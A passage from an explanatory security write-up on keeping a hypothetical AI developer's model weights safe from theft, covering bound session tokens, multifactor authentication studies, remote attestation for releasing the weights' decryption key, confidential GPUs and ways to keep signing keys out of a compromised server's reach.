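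In the second attack, the developer has switched to DPoP, so her token contains a hash of a public key whose private half is in her laptop's TPM. The thief sends the stolen token alone, and the server refuses it because no proof came with it. The thief then signs a proof with a new key pair. The signature is valid, but the server refuses the request because the key doesn't match the hash in the token. When the thief tries an old proof from the same log, the server rejects it because it has already recorded that proof's identifier.

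In the third attack, the engineer opens a malicious file and malware takes control of her laptop. The malware can't extract the private key, but it can have the TPM sign a proof, just as her own software does. The server receives the right token and a fresh proof from a laptop in the inventory, at the engineer's usual network address, so it grants the request. NIST acknowledges the same limit. In its example, an attacker who has a human resources employee's credentials and company device may still be able to open the employee database.

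Binding stops the second attack because the server requires a signature that the thief can't produce. The server doesn't require one in the first attack, and the attacker can produce it in the third. Bound tokens make token theft "a non-event", as the WorkOS article's title puts it, only when the thief is on another machine. Binding still makes the third attack harder, because the attacker has to keep control of the laptop and work through it while it is switched on. This gives the developer a chance to detect the malware and disconnect the machine.

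### Time limits, second approvers and repeated checks

The developer can also limit what malware on an approved laptop can do by giving the engineer no permanent access to sensitive systems. Instead, she requests access for a specific task, and it ends automatically after an hour. At one gigabit per second, an attacker could copy 450 gigabytes in that time, or about 22% of the 2 terabytes of weights, and could copy the whole file in five such sessions. A time limit therefore works best with a limit on the amount of data or on the operations allowed.

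Another method is to require approval from a second person. A colleague reads the request on their own device and signs it with their own security key. The policy engine checks that both signatures are valid and belong to different people. Malware on the engineer's laptop can't produce the colleague's signature, but it can wait for the engineer to make a legitimate request and then use the approved session. The approval should therefore specify the operation, such as running one named evaluation on one server, and the gateway should refuse anything else. The colleague is also likely to review requests less carefully if dozens arrive every day.

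The system can also keep checking after it has granted access. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide based on commercial products, calls for continuous assessment to establish and maintain access. Unusual behaviour, a change in the laptop's condition or a request for a different resource might trigger a new check.

The policy engine needs a record of past requests to detect unusual behaviour. NIST's example is an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An engine that evaluates each request separately may allow them all, because opening records is part of the job. One that keeps a history can raise an alarm or require a new login. If the hypothetical developer's system cut off a suspicious download after five minutes, the attacker would have 37.5 gigabytes, less than 2% of the weights. Malware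 that stayed within the engineer's normal pattern might go undetected. A more sensitive alarm would catch more of it, but would also interrupt legitimate work more often.

### Evidence from login studies

*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) summarises a year-long study by Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego, of how well extra login checks protect ordinary accounts. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts, 1.2 million users and 14 kinds of login challenge, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. When a login looked suspicious, for example because it came from a new location or device, Google asked for further proof of identity. The researchers measured how often each kind of proof stopped the attacker.

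| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% stopped | 96% stopped | 76% stopped |
| Prompt on a trusted phone | 100% stopped | 99% stopped | 90% stopped |
| Question, such as the last sign-in location | Effective, no figure given | As little as 10% stopped | Also vulnerable, no figure given |

No user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. This fits the design of FIDO2, which gives a fake site nothing it can use to log in to the real one. But Thomas and Moscicki don't say how many of those users the attackers targeted, so we can't calculate a success rate. People who choose security keys may also be more careful.

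The attackers who targeted specific people were mostly criminals for hire, who charged about $750 to break into an account. They impersonated relatives, colleagues, government officials or Google itself, and sometimes persisted for more than a month. Some used a fake login page that tested the victim's password immediately and then asked for the text-message code. Google estimated that one user in a million faced this level of risk. The staff of a leading AI developer probably face a higher risk, from attackers with much larger budgets.

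*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, covered accounts that organisations provide to their staff and customers. The researchers started with accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists examined the logs of a sample to determine which accounts attackers had taken over. To estimate the total number of compromised accounts, the researchers divided the number of confirmed cases by the share of all cases they estimated it represented, a method epidemiologists use for underreported conditions.

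Researchers estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. They compared existing accounts and did not randomly assign multifactor authentication. Organisations that turn it on may also patch their computers faster and train their staff better, which would account for some of the difference. The method also starts from suspicious activity, so it could miss an intruder who caused none.

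A second test in the same study avoids part of this problem by looking only at accounts under attack. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 with multifactor authentication where attackers had tried the password. The extra check failed in 1.44% of these cases. Failure rates were 0.97% for notifications in Microsoft's authenticator app, 0.99% for codes from the app and 1.66% for text messages. The breakdown doesn't include hardware security keys.

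A 1.44% failure rate is excellent for one account but less reassuring for a company. If an attacker has the passwords of 100 engineers and each attempt has an independent 1.44% chance of success, they have about a 77% chance of getting into at least one account. With app notifications, the chance is still about 62%. This calculation ignores that a determined attacker would also choose targets and adapt after each failed attempt.

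Neither study isolates attacks by states or measures how well bound tokens resist theft after login. In the first and third attacks on the engineer's session, her login was genuine and the attacker never had to pass a challenge. Storm-0558 didn't have to log in either, because it forged its tokens. The field evidence therefore supports replacing passwords and text-message codes with security keys, but the case for bound sessions depends mainly on the design of the protocols.

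### Lost keys, new laptops and emergencies

An attacker who can't beat a security key may instead attack the process for replacing a lost one. If the help desk will issue a new key after a phone call and a few personal questions, the account is only as secure as those questions. People regularly lose access to their devices. In an experiment reported by Thomas and Moscicki, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when challenged, and 34% couldn't recall their secondary email address.

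Recovery routes can also run through other accounts. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) maps them with account access graphs, which show how each account depends on login methods, recovery methods and other accounts. Such a graph might show that an engineer can reset a work account protected by a security key through a personal mailbox protected only by a password. A developer can close that route by giving each engineer two security keys at the start and requiring anyone who loses both to appear in person. The recovered account could then have low privileges for a day, which delays some of the engineer's work but gives colleagues time to notice an impostor.

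Enrolment raises a similar objection, because a new laptop has no trusted key to prove its identity. If a password is enough to enrol a laptop, someone who steals a password can enrol their own machine and receive a properly bound credential. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something similar with stolen VPN credentials. Google addresses this by adding every machine to its inventory on arrival, before an employee receives it. *BeyondCorp* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) describes an intermediate status for devices that are in the inventory but not yet trusted. These devices can download the software and patches they need to qualify, but can't reach sensitive services.

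The inventory also protects against a stolen certificate authority key. A thief with that key could create valid certificates for new machines, but Cittadini and colleagues explain that Google wouldn't trust the certificates until the machines were in the inventory. This makes the inventory a target. Osborn and colleagues warn that even accidental data mismatches for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications.

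Lockouts create pressure for exceptions. Google gives each exception an owner and an expiry date. King and colleagues treat an exception that people keep renewing as a sign that the control should be redesigned.

A failure of the policy system would be worse than an individual lockout. NIST warns that an entire organisation could stop functioning if the policy engine became unreachable, and the people who repair it might be locked out too. Google lets a very small group of maintainers restore an earlier state of the inventory from a log, and it has repair routes that don't depend on the Access Proxy. An attacker could try to steal these emergency credentials, or cause an outage so that someone uses them. The developer can reduce the danger by requiring two people for each use of an emergency account and triggering an alarm every time. The account should be able to restore the policy system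 but not open the weights or sign software.

The last objection is that the people who write the rules can grant access to anyone, deliberately or by mistake. NIST recommends logging and auditing every change, but an audit may come too late if someone has already copied the weights. Google divides the work among three teams: one writes the security policy, one maintains the inventory and one runs the engine that evaluates requests. A member of the policy team could still write a rule that grants too much access, so policy changes should need two approvers, like changes to sensitive code. Permission to read the policy should also be restricted, because an attacker could use the policy to work out which accounts are worth stealing.

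## Releasing the decryption key for weights only to a verified machine

The servers that run a model may restart when no engineer is there to touch a security key, and each server needs the 32-byte data key to decrypt the weights. A server could fetch the data key automatically with a password stored in its configuration file, but a thief could copy that password. With remote attestation, the server instead presents evidence of its hardware and loaded software, signed by a key inside its chips.

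*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for verifying a machine. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body for the internet. The machine being checked is called the attester. A verifier compares the attester's evidence with reference values, the measurements of approved hardware and software. A relying party then uses the verifier's result to decide whether to grant the request. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware that signed the evidence.

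At the hypothetical developer, the attester is an inference server, which runs the model to answer users' prompts. The relying party is the key-release service. The endorsers are AMD, which made the server's main processor, and Nvidia, which made its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. The developer's build team supplies reference values for its own software, and its security team writes the verifier's policy.

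### Recording what the machine loaded

In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a machine whose first program sits in read-only memory. That program measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The bootloader can't falsify its own measurement, because the first program put that measurement in protected storage before the bootloader ran.

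The protected storage is often a register that software can extend but not overwrite. The hardware applies one formula each time:

new register = hash(old register followed by new measurement)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the measurements of the bootloader, kernel and inference program are A, B and C. The final value is hash(hash(hash(0, A), B), C). If an attacker substitutes an altered kernel, its measurement enters the register before it runs. The altered kernel can then add the correct value C, but the result will differ from the approved one. To reach the approved value, the attacker would have to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, which would take about 2^256 attempts. Restarting the machine clears the register but also restarts the measurements.

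A guest inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) needs a different starting point for its chain of measurements, because the hypervisor that loads it may be hostile. The processor therefore measures the guest's initial memory itself, and the guest's firmware can continue the chain from there.

Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* extends the chain of measurements to the drivers, the inference program and any configuration that affects the policy. A change to any of them alters the measurements, so someone has to approve the new values before the updated image can receive a production key. The image also has no remote login, because an administrator could otherwise log in after startup and change the software without changing the recorded measurements.

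### From challenge to key

The server now has to send its measurements to the verifier and get the data key back over a network that an attacker may control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, and Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describe similar exchanges. For the hypothetical developer, the steps are:

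1. The guest generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory.
2. The guest requests the data key, and the verifier sends it a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The guest collects a signed report from each GPU. It hashes the nonce, its public key and the GPU reports together and passes the result to the processor.
4. The processor adds this hash to a report of the guest's measurements and signs the report.
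5. The verifier checks the signatures, recomputes the hash and compares the measurements with the approved values.
6. If the result satisfies the policy, the key-release service decrypts the data key with its master key, encrypts it to the guest's public key and sends it.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report. Birkholz and colleagues explain that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock, so a timestamp wouldn't work as well. A correct nonce proves that the hardware signed the report after the challenge, but the measurements in it may have been taken when the machine started, perhaps weeks earlier.

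The public key prevents a different attack, in which a thief forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine server and returns that server's genuine report. The key-release service would encrypt the data key to that server's public key, and the thief couldn't decrypt it without the server's private key, so the report works like a bound credential.

The verifier and the key-release service can be one program or two. In Birkholz and colleagues' background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the key-release service (the "relying party"), which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In their passport model, the server first obtains a signed result from the verifier and then shows it to the key-release service. The server can reuse that result, so if the developer withdraws approval for an image, a result issued earlier may still work until it expires.

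Cohere, an AI company, uses both models for a service in which customers verify its servers before sending them data. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the passports last only a few minutes.

### What the processor and the GPU each establish

AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of its Secure Encrypted Virtualization, and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) produce reports about a guest virtual machine, and Nvidia's GPUs produce reports about themselves.

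| Report | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Genuine AMD processor, its firmware version, the guest's initial contents, whether debugging is allowed | Software that the guest loads later, unless a virtual security chip records it; the GPU |
| Intel TDX | Genuine Intel processor, its firmware version, the guest's initial contents and later stages of startup, whether debugging is allowed | The GPU |
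| Nvidia GPU | Genuine Nvidia GPU, its firmware and driver measurements, debugging off, confidential mode on | The inference program and the rest of the guest |

Nvidia signs and publishes the expected measurements for its own components. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, a developer can compare a GPU's evidence with these measurements through Nvidia's remote service or with a verifier that the developer runs.

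Valid processor and GPU reports don't make it safe to release the key if they come from unrelated machines. Suppose a hostile host gives an approved guest a GPU with confidential mode switched off, then forwards the verifier's challenge to a properly configured GPU elsewhere. Both reports would be genuine and contain the right nonce, but the guest would send the weights to the unprotected GPU.

To prevent this, the guest's driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU and accepts a report only from the GPU at the other end. The guest then includes that report in the hash that the processor signs. The verifier can confirm from the measurements that the guest is running the approved driver, so it can rely on the driver to have made this check. Intel considers combined attestation more secure than GPU-only attestation because the GPU's protection depends on the processor's TEE to establish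 trust in the GPU and manage the data flow.

The key-release service should require every component of the machine to pass verification. If one of eight GPUs isn't in confidential mode, the weights on that GPU are exposed.

### Two ways to add the accelerator

The processor and GPU are separate chips, so the weights have to cross a connection between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to secure this connection.

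In the first, the accelerator (the general term for a GPU or similar chip) has its own TEE. In one version, only the accelerator receives the decryption key, and the main processor passes along encrypted weights that it can't read. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust the inference software on the main processor with the weights. In the other version, the processor's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator, so the developer has to trust both TEEs.

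The second approach is for accelerators without these features. The system either attaches the accelerator to the processor's TEE and uses hardware rules to prevent other software from reaching it, or treats a whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. The weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't consider this approach airtight and call for other protections, such as disabling the accelerator's debugging features. A whole virtual machine also contains more software that an attacker might exploit.

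The hypothetical developer's GPUs support the first approach, in the version with two TEEs. Red Hat (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts transfers in both directions at the connection's full speed, using keys that only the two TEEs hold, and that the encryption also detects tampering. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security study, found that Nvidia's design secures bulk data but not always the accompanying information. For example, the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the data that organise the command queue. A hostile host could observe and perhaps manipulate that data, but couldn't use it to read the weights.

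### One policy and four requests

The hypothetical developer keeps its inference servers in one data centre. The key-release service applies five rules:

1. AMD's signature is valid, and the processor's identifier is on the list for that data centre.
2. The measurements match an image that two engineers have approved for answering prompts.
3. The image is version 12 or later, the processor's firmware meets a minimum version, and debugging is off.
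4. Every GPU has approved firmware, is in confidential mode and has a report tied to this guest.
5. The report contains the verifier's nonce, which is no more than ten minutes old.

Four requests arrive on the same day.

| Request | Finding | Decision | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop with a stolen administrator password | No report from a listed processor | Refuse | 1 |
| A listed server with one altered program in its image | Measurements match no approved image | Refuse | 2 |
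| A listed server with version 11, which two engineers approved before anyone found a flaw in it | Approved measurements, but the version is too old | Refuse | 3 |
| A listed server with version 12 | Every check passes | Release the data key, encrypted to the guest's public key | All five |

The laptop fails because the policy doesn't accept a password as evidence. The attacker could instead buy a server with the same AMD processor. The approved image contains no secrets, so they could run an exact copy and obtain a genuine report with the right measurements. Only the list of processors in rule 1 would stop them. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. They add that someone with physical possession of a device can attempt further attacks on it.

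Rule 2 blocks release of the key after any change to the image, whether the change is a back door or an urgent security patch. The verifier can't distinguish the two by their hashes, so the engineers have to approve a patched image before a machine running it can receive the key.

The request from version 11 is the easiest to get wrong because its measurements are on the approved list, so without rule 3 the service would release the key. An attacker who controls the host could then start the old image, exploit its flaw and read the weights from inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" and warn developers to remove a retired image's access to decryption.

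Operators have a good reason to keep old images usable, since a new one may fail. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* instructs them to preserve rollback values when they update a guest image. If those values remain active, an old image with a security flaw can still get the key. The developer could move the values to an inactive list, require two approvals to restore one, and never restore a version it withdrew for a security flaw. Under these rules, if the new image fails overnight, the service may stay down until someone repairs it.

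Refusing new requests doesn't remove the data key from servers that already have it, so the developer also has to restart any machine running version 11. If the data key may have leaked, the developer should re-encrypt all 2 terabytes under a new key, though this protects only future copies of the file.

Even the fourth decision leaves the danger of a compromised guest, since version 12 may contain a flaw that nobody has found.

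### Running a model on a customer's hardware

The hypothetical developer owns its servers, but a bank or hospital may want to run a proprietary model on its own premises to keep its data on site. The developer doesn't want such a customer to copy the weights. Nvidia published a reference design for this situation, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, and last updated it in June 2026.

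In the design, the model's developer builds the guest image, encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy. The customer supplies the machines and decides what data enters the service and who may use it. A platform operator starts the guest, which must pass attestation before it receives the key. According to Nvidia's *Introduction*, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and doesn't see the customer's prompts or the model's answers.

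Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* gives a clear account of the intended protection. A host administrator shouldn't be able to read the guest's memory, take unencrypted weights from a disk, extract keys from ordinary secret stores or attach standard debugging tools. The same chapter has a list of things that the design doesn't protect against:

- a malicious guest image from the model's developer
- vulnerable inference code inside the guest
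- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system
- side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing
- physical attack

The operator can also switch the machine off or block its network, because the design offers no defence against denial of service.

The exclusion of physical attack matters a great deal when a developer ships encrypted weights to a customer. A developer can add guards and cameras to its own data centre, but at a customer's site it depends on the customer's guards, and the customer may be the attacker. The design therefore protects much better against a curious administrator or a network intruder than against an organisation willing to open its own servers and tamper with the hardware. Researchers have demonstrated such hardware attacks in laboratories.

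The detailed list of limits is a better guide than Nvidia's shorter statements, which leave them out. Nvidia writes in the *Conclusion* to the same design that "The model is secure", and claims on a page for developers that the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure". The mathematics of the signature can show that a particular key signed a particular report, but not that the approved software has no flaws or that nobody has extracted the key from the chip.

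### Who can make the service say yes

Anyone who can get the wrong machine approved can now read the weights without stealing the data key. That ability is spread across the people and systems that build the image, register its measurements, sign the policy and run the key-release service.

An attacker in the build pipeline can insert code before anyone measures the image. Engineers approve the measurements of the malicious image, and every server that loads it passes attestation. The SolarWinds intruders also attacked during the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed enclave build tools downloading over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

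Reproducible builds make it harder for an attacker to insert malicious code during the build. One team compiles the source code and publishes the resulting image. Other teams compile the same source on separate machines and check that their results match byte for byte. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging, or an attacker could insert the code during packaging. If the developer can't make the build reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest tools that compare the finished program with its source.

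A match shows that the image came from the source code, but any flaw or back door in the source will be in every team's build. The teams may also use the same compromised compiler or library. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only what the program needs, which leaves less outside code to audit. They also want every party that depends on the enclave to be able to inspect its source.

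The list of approved measurements needs its own protection, because an attacker who can add an entry can get malicious software approved without tampering with the build. The second version of Nvidia's design is for containers, which are packaged applications that run on shared clusters. In its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software provider and the platform operator register the approved measurements, called reference values. But the design is also supposed to keep the platform operator from accessing the weights. Unless the model's developer separately approves the reference values, an operator could register those of an image that leaks the weights.

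A signature protects the policy from alteration as long as the signing key is safe. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the policy inside the weights file, which uses envelope encryption with a separate data key for each block of weights. The file's owner signs the access rules, and the service that holds the master key checks the signature before following them. An attacker who had the signing key could sign a more permissive rule, and one who didn't could still look for an older file with looser rules, because its signature would remain valid. The service should therefore reject policies below a minimum version, as it does with images.

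Zhu and colleagues assume that the service holding the master key is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope. At an AI company, that service is among the most valuable targets for an attacker.

### The administrators of the key-release service

An attacker with the stolen administrator password from the first request can still decrypt the weights if the password also allows changes to the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer whose cloud administrator account is compromised. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, finds the key that protects them, and edits the policy to let themselves decrypt the weights without a server that passes attestation.

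Where the key-release service runs affects who can release the key. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice and may already support attestation rules, but the provider or anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account could bypass those rules. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but the developer then has to secure the network connection, protect the keys and check attestation evidence correctly, all of which are difficult.

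The third option is to run the key service inside the inference system's TEE, where it generates the key and never exports it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic believe that RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this setup. This setup is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. A service that keeps the key only in encrypted memory has to stay running, and a power cut could destroy the key.

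The developer must also choose whose verifier to use. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* gives customers the option of using Google's verifier instead of their own "if your trust model allows it". A developer that wants protection from its cloud provider shouldn't let that provider decide which machines pass.

Separating duties limits what one person can do. As Google does with its access rules, the hypothetical developer could divide the work among three teams: one builds the image, another approves its measurements and a third runs the key-release service. Any policy change would need two signatures. Similarly, in Nvidia's design, the authority that releases keys doesn't administer the host machines by default. Separating duties doesn't stop two people who collude, and it fails if one administrator has full control of the key-release service's machine and can remove the check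 for the second signature.

Running the key-release service in a TEE makes that bypass harder, but then somebody has to verify the service. Birkholz and colleagues allow a relying party to require that the verifier attest itself first. Cohere notes that Intel offers customers cryptographic proof that its own verifier was running unmodified code in genuine enclaves. The developer can add more checks like this, but it still has to trust that a chip maker's keys are safe and its hardware works as described.

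Public logs help people notice misuse. Cohere publishes each release of its attestation policy with a signature and an entry in Rekor, a public log, so outsiders could find the entry for a malicious policy issued through that process. But a log doesn't block anything, and somebody has to read it. An attacker could copy the weights within hours, so an auditor who checks the log each morning might be too late. A 24-hour delay on policy changes, like the one RAND recommends for code changes, would help, but it would also hold up urgent fixes. A developer that doesn't want to reveal its security rules could publish only their hashes and show the full text to auditors.

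Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs the key. This suits a very sensitive model with few users better than a large public service, where machines restart constantly and need the key again each time.

The developer can set a minimum version only after someone discovers a flaw, and raising it cuts off any server that hasn't been updated. Expired or unavailable reference data can also cut servers off. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* specifies that the signed GPU reference values must be reachable at attestation time and that isolated sites should store copies in advance. Despite these risks, withholding the key whenever a check fails is still the right default for weights.

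### What the documents leave untested

A reader can check the logic of a protocol from its design document, without an experiment. For example, a reader can work out that a fresh nonce defeats a replayed report, that an unbound GPU report leaves a gap, and that whoever edits the policy controls the weights. Testing an implementation is necessary to find out whether its verifier checks the nonce and whether the staff keep the list of processors accurate.

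To validate its design, Nvidia built and ran it on Dell servers, each with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, using verification and key-management software from the security company Fortanix. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists four outcomes: the guest starts, attestation succeeds, the service releases a test key, and the model answers requests. None of these tests whether the service refuses a machine that fails verification, so a faulty service that approved every machine and gave the key to anyone would also pass.

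Nvidia's change-control rules call for attestation tests that should pass and tests that should fail after an update to the verifier or key service. Its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists denial as the expected result when evidence doesn't match. The validation profile gives no results for tests that should fail. The hypothetical developer could run the three refused requests from the table against its own service, using a key that protects nothing, and repeat them after every update. It should also test a replayed report, a GPU outside confidential mode and a policy change with one signature. Passing would show that the service refuses these requests, but a skilled attacker would look for one that nobody had tried.

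*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that parts of Nvidia's system are still hard to analyze for security because the details aren't public. A developer can reproduce its own image from source, but it has to rely largely on Nvidia's assurances about the GPU's internal firmware.

The designs also cover a smaller system than a frontier developer would use. Nvidia's validated configuration assigns one GPU to each guest, with about 96 gigabytes of memory. The hypothetical developer would need at least 21 such GPUs, across three servers, just to hold its 2 terabytes of weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and exclude both training and the connections between accelerators. Running a model of that size would require constantly sending data across those connections, as would training one on a much larger cluster.

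## Protecting keys when the guest system is compromised

A key-release service checks a server before releasing a key, but the server may then run for weeks while its inference program reads prompts from strangers. Suppose the hypothetical developer's version 12 has had the data key for a week when an attacker sends a malformed request that exploits an unknown flaw and makes the program run the attacker's instructions. The attack changes the program's memory but none of the files that the hardware measured at startup. So if the key-release service asks for another report with a fresh nonce, the processor still signs one with the approved measurements.

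An attacker who controls the guest sends requests from the right machine running the approved image, so the requests meet four of the six conditions in the access rule (identity, device, software and place). Only time limits or a requirement for someone else's approval could still block them. Since attestation won't detect this attacker, the developer has to limit in advance what the guest can reach.

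### Copying a key from an attested server

*Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes an attack on a server that uses attestation to prove itself to its clients. As in the key-release exchange, the processor signs a report, here called an attestation token, that contains a hash of the server's public key. Each client checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the key at the other end of its TLS connection.

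An attacker who finds a bug that lets them read the server program's memory can copy the private key. They can then download the token from the server's public address and use both to set up their own server, with no further need for access to the original machine. The signature is genuine and the hash matches, so a new client sends its data to the attacker.

Kolga and Albers cite other researchers' design principle that attestation shouldn't depend on a secret that a temporary compromise could reveal. The private key should therefore be kept where the guest system can use it but not read it.

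### Four places to keep the key

The most familiar place is an HSM or a cloud provider's key service, which receives data from the guest and returns a signature.

A developer can also run the signing program in a separate enclave, a TEE of its own with one narrow connection to the guest. The signing program can be far smaller than an inference server, so it should have fewer flaws. Separation can also protect the key from bugs that expose the server's memory. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug let attackers read memory from web servers, including private keys. It could not have exposed a key held in another process, and an enclave adds a boundary enforced by hardware.

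On AMD machines with SEV-SNP, the boundary can lie inside the guest. The processor divides the guest into privilege levels and prevents less privileged software from reading memory reserved for level 0, the most privileged. A small program at level 0, the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), provides a virtual TPM, a software version of a laptop's security chip. The operating system and the server program run at level 2. The server uses the virtual TPM to generate its TLS key and receives a handle, a reference number for requesting signatures. In the attack above, the thief would find only the handle, which doesn't work on another machine.

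Kolga and Albers designed their server to shut down if the SVSM fails to start. Falling back to a key in ordinary memory would keep the service running, but the operator might not notice that the key was no longer protected. Google Cloud, where Kolga works, offers the virtual TPM as a preview. Kolga and Albers explain why the attack should fail but report no attempt to break the system.

The last option relies on the hypervisor to keep two virtual machines apart. *Protecting Cryptographic Keys and Functions From Malware Attacks* (Parker, 2010) puts the key and the signing program in a trusted machine and has the user work in the other.

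| Where the key is | What must remain uncompromised | What the attacker may control |
|---|---|---|
| HSM or cloud key service | The device's firmware, the service's access policy and its administrators' accounts | The guest and its host |
| Separate enclave | The enclave's program and the processor's isolation | The guest and its host |
| Virtual TPM at privilege level 0 | The SVSM's code and the AMD processor that enforces the levels | The guest's operating system and the host |
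| Memory or a virtual machine guarded by the hypervisor | The hypervisor, the processor and, in Parker's design, the trusted virtual machine | The guest's operating system |

The design in the last row relies on the hypervisor, whereas a TEE is designed for the case where the hypervisor may be malicious. The hypervisor-based design suits a developer that runs its own machines and worries about flaws in its server software, but it doesn't protect against a rogue administrator at a cloud provider.

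### Lixom: a key that the guest can run but not read

Hornetz, Gerlach and Schwarz, in *Lixom* (2025), keep the key inside the guest but make it unreadable there, even to the guest's kernel.

Lixom writes a key into a program's instructions instead of storing it as data, as programs usually do. For example, one instruction might put the number 7391, a piece of the key, into a register, a tiny store inside the processor. Lixom then makes the page of memory that contains these instructions execute-only, so that the processor can run them but no software in the guest can read or change them. Intel's Extended Page Tables have this setting, but the ordinary page tables on Intel and AMD processors, which the guest's kernel controls, do not. The hypervisor controls the Extended Page Tables, so a compromised kernel can't remove the restriction.

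A guest needs a way to create execute-only pages and reclaim the memory later. In what Hornetz and colleagues call page locking, the hypervisor locks a page that already contains the key when the guest requests it. If the guest later requests an unlock, the hypervisor erases the page first.

Running the instructions loads the key into the registers, where the kernel could read it by interrupting the program at the right moment. Register clearing prevents this. The hypervisor handles every interrupt first. If the processor was running a protected page, the hypervisor overwrites the registers that may hold key material and leaves a marker in one register before the kernel gets control. The program regularly checks for the marker and, if it finds it, reloads the key and continues from the last safe point.

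These protections put strict limits on the program. It has 512 bytes of protected register space for the key and all intermediate results, and must encrypt anything else before writing it to memory. The part that handles the key normally has to fit on one 4-kilobyte page, because the kernel could replace a second page with one containing instructions that reveal the registers. The programmer also has to remove every jump whose destination comes from memory, because the attacker could change the destination.

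Hornetz and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over the guest's kernel completely. This attacker can read and overwrite all unprotected memory, run code inside the victim program and interrupt it at will. They can also use Spectre and similar attacks, which leak data by exploiting work the processor does ahead of time. The researchers exclude attacks that induce hardware faults, such as flipped bits in memory. Some processor flaws leak the contents of the vector registers directly, and Lixom relies on manufacturers' updates to fix those. The guest handles the key before locking the page, so an attacker who already controls the kernel at that point can copy the key.

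The researchers wrote protected versions of AES-128 encryption, a password check and HMAC-SHA256, which uses a shared key to produce a tag that authenticates a message. Some login systems authenticate their tokens with HMAC. None of the three produces public-key signatures, so the experiments don't show that Lixom can protect a release key or a certificate authority's key.

Other researchers have run public-key algorithms from registers alone, but this can be slow. In an earlier part of his dissertation, Parker kept an RSA signing key in registers. A 1024-bit signature took 8.8 milliseconds instead of 2.0 because the registers had no room for the extra values that a standard shortcut requires.

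Lixom's effect on speed depends on the task. HMAC throughput was 13.4% lower than with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Most AES tests ran faster than with OpenSSL, by up to 6%. Setting up a new key is slower because it requires calls to the operating system and the hypervisor. Hornetz and colleagues measured the effect on nginx, a web server that constantly changes keys, and found that it handled about 18% fewer requests per second. Running nginx inside an Intel SGX enclave, an older kind of TEE, cut requests per second by 83%, although that test used a different hypervisor. In the nginx test, Lixom protected the keys that encrypt each connection. The prototype has no code to protect the long-term private key that a web server uses to prove its identity.

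Lixom stops the attacker from reading the key but not from running the protected instructions. If the key is an HMAC key, the attacker could have the program authenticate a login token they wrote themselves.

### Two hours with a signing service

Every design in the table has this weakness. Kolga and Albers acknowledge that a compromised server can keep requesting signatures through its handle. They propose detecting unusual behaviour and cutting off the server's access, which they claim takes seconds, but they give no measurements. Parker borrows the name "hit-and-stick" for malware that breaks in, stays hidden and sends messages to whatever holds the key.

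Suppose an attacker controls the hypothetical developer's login server for two hours before the developer shuts it down.

| What the attacker can use | Signatures in two hours | After the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the key | As many as their own computers can make, with no record | More signatures until the developer revokes the key |
| A signing service that allows 10 signatures a second | 72,000, all logged | No new signatures |
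| A signing service that allows one a minute | 120, all logged | No new signatures |

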